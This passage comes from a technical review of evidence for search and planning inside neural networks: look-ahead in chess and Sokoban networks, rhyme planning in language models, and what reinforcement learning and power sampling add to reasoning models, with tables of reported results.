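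von Recum and colleagues also had another model paraphrase the trace without changing its content. That removed many of the doubtful phrases, made the continuations shorter and lowered accuracy. Phrases such as "let me check" may therefore do some work by making a check more likely to follow. The paraphrase altered the whole style of the text, however, so the loss could also come from asking a model to continue in an unfamiliar manner.

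Smaller edits to a chain of thought have revealed less. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports negative results from changing or deleting single steps, and relies instead on removing many steps at once. A long trace often repeats its results, so the model can probably recover a missing step from the surrounding text.

None of these edits tests the effect of the verdict alone. For the invented trace, the decisive test would keep 4 + 9 and the failed sums that follow it, replace "Dead end" with "This looks promising", and compare how often the model moves on to 13 − 9. If the rate stayed the same, the written verdict would have no effect on that move, although the failed sums might still have prompted it. A further test would remove those sums too. If the model still moved on to 13 − 9 just as often, it would be following its usual order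 of attempts.

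## Whether a network searches within a single forward pass

A model might reject a failed attempt in its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next during a forward pass, without writing that the attempt failed. Hydari and Iqbal say that a standard forward pass neither searches nor branches at random. It applies the same layers in the same order to every input. They attribute any exploration of several candidates to a program outside the model, but a network can compare alternatives without branching.

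### How a fixed circuit could search

For the number puzzle, an engineer could build a circuit with 3,888 groups of units, one for each line of play. Every group would calculate the result of its own line, and a later layer would pass on a line whose result was 24. Every input would go through exactly the same operations, yet the circuit would generate candidates, score them and return one because of its score. Even picking the larger of two scores takes no branching. It needs only addition, subtraction and an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, which is common in neural networks:

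max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, this gives 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. Whether a forward pass contains a search therefore depends on what the network has learned to compute, and the fixed order of its layers doesn't determine the answer.

An internal search needs activations that represent different possible continuations, and scores that determine which continuation shapes the output. Scores alone are not enough, because a spam filter also computes them. Studies of "planning" in networks can report that the activations represent a future token or move, that they represent several alternatives at once, or that the network chooses between those alternatives by a score. Only the last finding would pass the three-part test for search.

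Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set a similar standard. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone can't establish that a system is an optimiser, because the definition concerns internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but the cap's designer did the searching for a good shape. Likewise, training optimises an image classifier, but the classifier generally doesn't optimise anything itself. When training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser. Their definition is stricter than the three-part test, which doesn't require an explicit objective.

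### Reading and changing activations

Researchers use probes to find out what information a network's activations contain. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations, such as a move the network will make later. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form a simple classifier can extract, but the network may not use it. Researchers also train the same probe on a network with random weights to check how much of the success comes from the probe itself.

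To test whether particular activations affect the output, researchers change them partway through a forward pass and let the network finish. Patching copies in activations from a run on a different input, ablation sets activations or connections to zero, and steering adds a chosen vector. If the output changes as predicted, the altered activations probably helped produce it. But any large disturbance can damage a network's output, so a good experiment also makes similar changes elsewhere for comparison.

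### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and one forward pass turns a position into a probability for every legal move. Without search, it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a token, so researchers can examine the activations for one square at a time.

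Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version doesn't, because simple rules of thumb were less likely to solve these. Each puzzle has one best line, consisting of a move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up move. They altered each position slightly, for example by adding a piece, and patched activations from the altered position into a run on the original. In layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55.

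One component in layer 12 often passes information from the follow-up move's square to the first move's square. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the follow-up move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. These results are strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. But the puzzles were selected to require look-ahead, so the results don't show how often the network does this in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, which they say might be called search.

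*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines 609 puzzles in which the network split its probability about evenly between two first moves. Patching the activations at the square of one line's follow-up move often raised the odds of the other line's first move. The activations therefore seem to represent both lines, and both affect the choice. Part of this effect arises because probabilities must add up to one, so weakening one move strengthens the other. The layer-12 component also appeared to handle the two lines independently. The results fit a network that scores each line separately and then favours the one with the higher score, which would be a small search. However, Cruz cautions that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

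A network can also represent a winning line and then play something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied Leela's output stage to the activations of earlier layers to see which move the network would have chosen at each depth. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final layer didn't. The network also showed signs of look-ahead on these "forgotten" puzzles, but its late layers shifted towards safer moves, while the right move was often a sacrifice. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered the right move in 71.7% of them. With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

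Leela's network also estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Each estimate requires another forward pass, so comparing the two is a one-move search outside the network. On these puzzles, even that short search would nearly always have favored the correct move over the one chosen in a single pass.

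### Competing plans in Sokoban

The clearest evidence that a network chooses by score comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. Researchers have studied a type of recurrent network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the rules. It runs its three layers three times before each move and carries activations over to the next move. Each move therefore uses nine layers of computation in sequence, and a plan can develop over several moves, so this is not a single pass through a feed-forward network.

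Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They used probes to read off the direction in which a network would later push a box from each square. These directions joined up into routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving.

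Another experiment used levels with a short route and a long one, and steered the network towards the long one. Steering the last layer changed the player's route in 98.8% of attempts and a box's route in 80.6%. With random vectors, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. These results show that the plans affect what the network does. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker and consists of examples, such as one where a direct route appeared in the activations and was replaced by a longer one when the direct route turned out to be blocked.

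Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. They found 59 groups of activations, called path channels, that mark where a box or the player will later move in a given direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of them reduced it by 41.3%, and erasing the 37 channels that are not path channels reduced it by 10.5%.

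The weights between path channels extend each route about one square at a time. An obstacle produces negative values that travel back along the route and erase it, so another can take its place. If two routes for the same box conflict, each suppresses the other, and the one with the stronger activation survives. When the researchers set the suppressing weights to zero, both routes remained active.

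This meets all three conditions for a search. The network holds two candidate routes, their activation strength serves as a score, and the score determines which one it keeps. The search is also adaptive, because the failure of one route affects which route develops next. But it takes time, and in one example with two equally good routes, the network settled on one only at its second step.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. Whether it is one depends on how explicit the objective has to be. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the activation strengths don't reflect the length of a route. The network tends to take shorter routes because they connect a box to its target sooner. It clearly has a score, but whether that score is an explicitly represented objective is more debatable.

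Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network, so recurrence may not be essential. But none of these networks is a language model. Each learned a single game with exact rules, and Leela's network learned from the results of a tree search. These networks show that training can produce look-ahead and even search, but not that it has done so in a model trained on text.

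### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming poetry can test whether a language model plans ahead, because the rhyme comes at the end of the line. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku settles on a rhyming word before it starts the line, then writes towards that word, rather than looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it", which it could follow with a line ending in "rabbit".

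*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises the evidence. Anthropic's researchers trained a second network to re-express Claude's activations as 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing both and adding a feature for "green" changed the final word only when the researchers intervened at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a different word made Claude end the line with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, either because their method missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan.

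The words leading up to the rhyme changed too. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the plan?* that Claude normally compared hunger to a starving rabbit, but described it as a powerful habit when the "rabbit" features were suppressed. The activations represented two possible endings, and the stronger one shaped the line. To demonstrate a search, researchers would still need to identify what scores the two words and show that changing the scores changes the choice. Otherwise, "rabbit" and "habit" could be two associations of different strength, like the two most probable entries in a table of next tokens.

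Maar and colleagues looked for planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they took first lines ending in that sound and averaged a model's activations at the end of the line. They then subtracted one sound's average from another's to get a vector for steering the model from one rhyme to the other. Steering at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly.

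That result alone is weak evidence of planning, especially when the steering is applied to the first line's last word. Later forward passes can read the activations stored for earlier tokens. If steering changes how the model represents the sound of that word, a model that only improvises could still produce the new rhyme by attending to the word when it reaches the end of the second line.

The words leading up to the rhyme are more informative. Steering one model from "-ing" to "-ight" changed its line from one about how "true joy will sing" to one describing something bathed in golden light. Maar and colleagues also took second lines out of their poems, removed the last word and had the model supply it again. In every model, the new word had the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line, so the rest of the second line must already have been leading towards the rhyme.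 They found similar effects with questions whose answer was a noun, where steering at the question mark could change the answer and the choice of "a" or "an" before it.

Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning universal, but other results conflict with that claim. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and Watts (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B improvised on the poem task where Claude had planned. On programming problems, it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. Jacopin reports that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argued that it emerges as models get larger.

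Jacopin tried to reproduce the line-break result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Adding a feature for a rhyme word had an effect only right next to the word being predicted, where it can influence the output directly. When Jacopin added the feature at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the rhyme word appeared as the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the line's rhyme didn't change. Jacopin had selected features by the words they make more likely, a method that could miss a plan stored in another form. In a further test that didn't rely on features, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention.

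These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Jacopin's replacement test did not change the last word of the previous line, which is one of the two places where Maar and colleagues steered the model. A small model might store the rhyme information at that word rather than at the line break. The studies also use different definitions. Nainani and Watts require the model to select a particular future word, while Maar and colleagues mostly tested for a rhyme sound. A model could favor words ending in "-ight" without having selected "light".

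| Experiment | Represents a future token or move | Represents several alternatives | Chooses between them by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela (Jenner and colleagues) | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Leela (Cruz) | Yes | Yes, in positions with two good moves | Suggestive evidence |
| Sokoban (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, over several recurrent steps |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | Yes, in about half of the poems | Yes | Not shown |
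| 23 open models (Maar and colleagues) | Yes, usually a rhyme sound or an answer | Not tested | Not tested |
| Four small open models (Jacopin) | Not found at the line break | Not found | Not found |

### What depth allows

The number of layers limits how many steps a forward pass can perform in sequence. Maar and colleagues quote an objection by Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) that a system which takes constant time to produce each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. This is a good argument against a forward pass solving arbitrarily large search problems, but it doesn't rule out searches small enough to fit within the layers. The circuit for the number puzzle, for example, needs only three rounds of arithmetic and a comparison.

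Width also limits how much a network can search in a single forward pass. A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 22 billion sequences of seven moves. Leela's network has 109 million weights and can't devote a separate unit to each sequence. It can represent only a small selection, which its training determines. Cruz found traces of the seventh move in the activations, but a probe could read it only poorly, and it appeared to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

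Parallel computation can let a network search across more steps than it has layers. Suppose a network must determine whether one point in a graph can be reached from another. If each layer followed one link, ten layers would cover ten links. But a layer can also combine the results of earlier layers. If the network has computed which points lie within four links of every point, the next layer can join pairs of these paths to find all the points within eight. The distance doubles at every layer, so ten layers could cover about a thousand links.

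Saparov and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found that small transformers can learn a method of this kind. Each layer enlarged the set of points known to be reachable from every point. With suitable training examples the models learned the task, but it became harder to learn as the graphs grew. Neither adding weights nor having the models write out the search as text solved this problem. The obstacle in these experiments was therefore learning the method, since weights that perform it can exist even if training doesn't find them. The models were small and trained only on graphs, so the result is weaker evidence about large language models.

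### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Writing a chain of thought gives a model more forward passes, but each pass adds only one token to the text. If the last layer gives two next steps almost equal weight, the token records only one of them. Later passes can also read stored activations from earlier tokens, but each layer reads only what the layer below it produced, so the last layer's result can reach the first layer of a later pass only through the token.

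In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao and colleagues (2024) removed this bottleneck by feeding the last layer's vector back in as the next input. Their model did better than one using written chain of thought on a logic task that required following links between concepts, but worse on grade-school mathematics. When they translated the vectors back into words, several possible next steps had substantial probability. They interpret this as a search that keeps several paths open and gradually narrows them down.

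*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu et al., 2025) proved that such a method can work. It describes a two-layer transformer that adds together the vectors for all the points it has reached in a graph, and each further forward pass extends every path by one link. The transformer keeps all the alternatives until the end, when it compares two possible destinations and picks the one that the combined vector contains. This takes several forward passes, so the proof doesn't show that one is enough. The proof also establishes only what a suitable set of weights could do. In a trained model, a vector that favours two next steps may only express uncertainty about which comes next, as an ordinary next-token distribution does.

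## How training stores the results of search in the weights

A network that does no searching when it runs can still owe its answers to search, because training may have done the searching beforehand. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works this way. For each answer in a group sampled from the same question, the GRPO algorithm sets the strength and direction of the update by

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

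where r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation cover the group. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If all 16 are wrong, none differs from the mean and the question has no effect on the weights. A question that the model answers correctly once in a thousand attempts produces a useful group only 1.6% of the time.

This is generate-and-test. The program discards the text of the answers, but their scores determine which answers the new weights make more likely. The search also adapts during training, since each group comes from a distribution that earlier scores have changed.

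### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

In expert iteration, a method from 2017, a network guides a search, and the search finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then makes the network imitate those moves, and the improved network guides the next search. AlphaZero used this cycle to learn board games from self-play.

In the earlier example of Monte Carlo tree search on the number puzzle, the network gave the three opening moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but after nine rounds the search had tried them three, four and two times. AlphaZero's training uses each move's share of the tries as the target, so it would push the probabilities towards 0.33, 0.44 and 0.22. A second output of the network learns to predict who wins the game.

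Developers often train language models without tree search. They sample complete answers, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the model on them. DeepSeek's researchers tried training with tree search for R1 and abandoned it. Reinforcement learning differs from simple filtering mainly in that it also uses the wrong answers, by making them less likely.

### Chess from stored evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used chess to test how much of a search a network can store in its weights. Their paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first appeared as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. They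 then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimates.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 rounds of tree search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move probabilities only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 rounds of tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |
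| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Memorisation can't explain the transformer's results, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

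The network also remains well below its teacher, Stockfish. Its tournament rating is 412 points lower, so it would be expected to score about 9 points in 100 games between them. Larger networks did better, but Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether further scaling would close the gap. Similarly, adding tree search raised the ratings of AlphaZero and Leela by 693 and 566 points, even though their networks had learned from such searches.

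"Without search" also needs qualification, because the transformer scores each legal move separately and the program plays the one with the highest score, which is a search one move deep under the three-part test. In a test with smaller networks, a version that outputs a move directly from a single forward pass solved 65.7% of puzzles, while the version that scores every move solved 83.3%. Much of that difference arose because the direct version had less training data, since each position supplies one best move but about 30 evaluations. The program also used Stockfish when the top five moves all seemed to win, because the network couldn't tell a quick win from a slow one and sometimes drifted between plans. The experiment still shows that a network can store most of the benefit of a deep search, at least in a game with exact rules and an engine to label billions of moves.

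### What a reward does to the distribution

For language models, a short calculation gives the best result that reward training could achieve. Many methods maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this training:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A larger β makes departures more costly. The distribution that maximises this is

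π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which then becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is never positive. It reaches zero exactly when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly with probability 0.1, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.25. The factor for correct answers is e⁴, or about 54.6. The new probability of a correct answer is therefore

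(0.1 × 54.6) / (0.1 × 54.6 + 0.9) ≈ 0.86

If the reference model answers a question correctly with probability 0.1, best-of-n sampling with a perfect verifier succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.850 for 18 samples and 0.865 for 19, so one sample from the trained model is about as likely to be correct as the best of 18 or 19 from the reference model. The equivalent number of samples varies by question. For the same training, it is about 44 when the starting probability is 0.01 and only about 6 when it is 0.5.

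Training resembles best-of-n sampling in more than accuracy. Training multiplies every correct answer's probability by the same factor, so one that was three times as likely as another stays three times as likely. Best-of-n with a perfect verifier also preserves these proportions if it returns a random correct sample. Neither method can produce an answer to which the reference model gives a probability of exactly zero, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero and best-of-n never samples such an answer.

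Softmax never gives exact zeros, however, so the formula rules out very little. With β at 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and the ideal distribution would return a one-in-a-billion solution about a third of the time. In practice, training is limited to what the model happens to sample. It would need about a billion samples to come across that solution once, so it would almost never reach the ideal distribution.

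### Base models overtake trained ones at large k

One of the main disputes about reasoning models is whether this kind of training adds solutions or only makes existing ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines this using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If training adds solutions, the trained model should stay ahead of the base model no matter how many samples each draws.

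Models trained with reinforcement learning usually lost their lead over the starting models when both were given many attempts at each problem. The mathematics experiments compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B, before and after training with GRPO. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems to AIME 2024. The trained models led with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up and moved ahead once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Results were similar for programming and for problems with pictures, although the starting models in those experiments had already had some post-training.

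Yue and colleagues also tracked one model, Qwen2.5-7B, while training it on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved in two sets outside the training data.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
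| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Single-attempt accuracy kept rising while coverage on Omni-MATH fell. But this pattern is less general than the paper's summary suggests. After 150 steps, the trained model was still slightly ahead of the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, and so were the models trained with the paper's five other algorithms. The differences are small and the scores are close to the ceiling, so a larger k might reverse them.

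Two further analyses support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in at least one attempt, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The trained model's answers also had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that the base model assigned their tokens high probability on average. The perplexity result covers only two problems and is weak evidence of how often the base model would write the whole answer.

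Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's answers, gave a different result from reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-weight model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Its training data contained solutions from outside its own distribution, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. Yue and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning in language models with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from random play and kept improving. The space of possible texts is so much larger than Go's that a language model can't start from random output. It relies on pretraining to produce anything worth rewarding, and its attempts seldom stray far from what pretraining made likely.

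### Questions gained and lost

Averages can hide changes in which questions a model solves. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their starting models question by question. It drew 4,096 or 8,192 answers to each mathematics problem and usually 1,024 or 2,048 to questions in other subjects. A question counts as gained if only the trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did.

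| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of this turnover is luck. If a model has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it will get at least one correct answer in 8,192 attempts only about 56% of the time, so two runs of the same model would often have different results. But luck should produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so it could easily explain a split of 16 to 23, but 48 to 175 is far too uneven.

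The losses are surprising because Wu and colleagues prove that the ideal distribution under the reward formula never lowers pass@k for any k, since it makes correct answers no less likely than before training on every question. The losses must therefore come from differences between real training and the ideal. All questions share the same weights, so a change that helps with one can hurt another. Each update also uses only a few samples, and if they contain only one of two good methods, the other can lose probability even though it never failed. Many training runs, including most of Yue and colleagues' experiments, also leave out the penalty. When Yue and colleagues restored a small one, single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same and pass@128 fell.

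Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems in two ways, by imitation (supervised fine-tuning) and by reinforcement learning. On the Minerva benchmark, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8% against 36.0%), but the fine-tuned model scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.1%). The base model scored 63.2% with 256 attempts, so fine-tuning increased the share of problems the model could solve in that many attempts, while reinforcement learning reduced it.

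### Longer training, lucky guesses and harder problems

One reply is that most experiments stop training too early. ProRL, a paper from NVIDIA, trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and argues that this does expand what a model can solve, especially where the starting model was weak. The method periodically replaces the reference model with the current one, which lets the gains compound in the idealised formula. With β at 0.25, a solution with a probability of 0.001 rises to 0.05 after one round, and to 0.75 after a second round that starts from the updated model.

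The first row of the table above is a ProRL model, and it lost more questions than it gained. Four members of Wu's team also worked on ProRL, so the finding doesn't come from a rival group. Their results do support the reply on some tasks. On a puzzle called boxnet, ProRL's first version solved 49.2% of cases within 16,384 attempts, compared with 34.5% for its starting model. In colouring graphs with 20 points, the trained model was right 88% of the time on its first attempt, while the starting model needed 4,096 attempts to reach 90%.

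Formatting complicates these comparisons. ProRL's training included puzzles of this kind, and the starting model often gave usable answers in a form the verifier rejected, such as a fraction in the wrong notation. Wu and colleagues adjusted the prompts and the grading so that these answers would count. Otherwise, a model that had only learned the expected format would appear to have learned to solve new problems.

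A second objection is that, at large k, base models could get credit for lucky guesses on problems they can't solve. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues proposed counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and Wu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning looks better by that measure.

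Guessing doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. In grade-school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The samples are small, but the same crossover appears in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

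Another weakness of standard benchmarks is that base models already solve nearly all the problems at large k, which leaves almost no room for a trained model to show anything new. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues built *MATH-Beyond* (2025), presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, to address this. They collected high-school mathematics problems that open models with up to 8 billion weights failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. The core set has 41 problems that none of the models used for the selection solved, and a larger set has 181 problems that at least one model failed to solve.

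The construction favours trained models, because the starting models score zero by design, while even a second run of an unchanged model would probably solve a few problems by luck. Yet the ProRL model and DeepScaleR, another 1.5-billion-weight model trained with reinforcement learning, did poorly with 1,024 attempts. This is good evidence that the methods used to train small open models up to 2025 rarely took them far beyond their starting points. It doesn't show what the much larger training runs behind current commercial models can do.

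### Borrowing a few tokens

A result from Zhang, Lu and colleagues' *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) suggests that pass@k misses part of what training stores. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside a version of it trained by reinforcement learning and compared the two models' most probable tokens at each position. Where these differed, they used the trained model's token, and elsewhere they sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. The table gives results on 120 AIME problems.

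| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The first two rows show the familiar pattern, and the base model catches up with the trained model at k = 256. The combination kept nearly all of the trained model's single-attempt accuracy and had the best coverage. Its lead over the trained model at k = 256 is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model is less certain. An 8-billion-weight pair gave similar results. Grading covered only final answers, so lucky guesses may have raised all the figures at large k.

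The first borrowed token in every combined answer was "Alright", and making the base model begin with that word, with no other help, recovered 35% of the improvement from training. Most of the benefit came from later tokens, and simple rules couldn't reproduce it. For example, the trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed kinds of places cut its accuracy to 4.5%. Training had evidently stored something about where a check is useful. Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that training created solutions the base model couldn't reach, because no finite number of samples can establish that.

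### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only makes likely answers likelier, a sampler should be able to do the same with no training at all. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by drawing answers from a base model's "power distribution", which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales:

p_α(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^α

With α above 1, the power distribution makes probable answers more likely and improbable ones less likely. It applies the power to whole answers, whereas lowering the temperature applies it to one token at a time. Suppose the opening A leads to a single answer of probability 0.4, while B leads to two answers of probability 0.3 each. At α = 4, the power distribution opens with A 61% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is larger than 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴. Sampling at the equivalent temperature of 0.25 opens with A only 16% of the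 time, because the power is applied to B's total probability of 0.6, and 0.4⁴ is much smaller than 0.6⁴. In effect, the power distribution favors openings whose best continuations are highly probable.

Computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program writes a block of 192 tokens. It then picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there on, and decides whether to keep the new version y′ in place of the old version y. The probability of keeping it is

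min(1, [p(y′)^α · q(y | y′)] / [p(y)^α · q(y′ | y)])

where q(y′ | y) is the chance of proposing y′ when y is the current text. If the rewrites are ordinary samples and α is 4, the program keeps a version half as probable as the old one about one time in eight, and always keeps a more probable one. After ten such attempts it adds another block.

This is an adaptive search under the three-part test. There are alternatives, the model's own probability helps decide which one survives, and each new attempt starts from the survivor. It uses no verifier. On MATH-500, Karan and Du found that it nearly matched a model trained with GRPO:

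| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling also solved more problems than the GRPO model when both had several attempts. But a low temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary sampling and requires no extra computation, while power sampling generated nearly nine times as many tokens. The paper's largest lead, 60 points in programming with the small model Phi-3.5-mini, is over a model that GRPO had made worse at programming.

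Later samplers need less computation. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few high-entropy points, so its sampler concentrates the rewriting there. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy to the original method at 7 to 40 times the speed.

When Zhang and colleagues ran the original sampler on MATH-500 with three base models, it recovered 18–27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On the harder AIME 2024 and 2025 problems, it brought no consistent gain over ordinary sampling, and the share of attempts with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The team capped answers at 8,192 tokens, so a longer limit might have helped somewhat.

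"Sharpening" can mean strengthening whatever the base model already prefers, as power sampling does, or shifting probability toward answers that earn a reward, as reward training does. This difference may explain why power sampling works on some problems and fails on others. Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.7 and the right one 0.3. Power sampling at α = 4 would return the right answer 3% of the time, while reward training at β = 0.25 would ideally raise its probability to 96%. Power sampling helps only when the base model already favors the right answer. A reward adds information about which answers are correct, even if the base model could already produce all of them.

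Training can also store the results of sampling that takes a lot of computation. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes models to draw directly from distributions that are otherwise impractical to sample, such as the distribution of possible middles for a text with a given beginning and end. The method trains a model to match the whole target distribution, so it preserves variety that ordinary reward training tends to lose.

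### Training for the search that will follow

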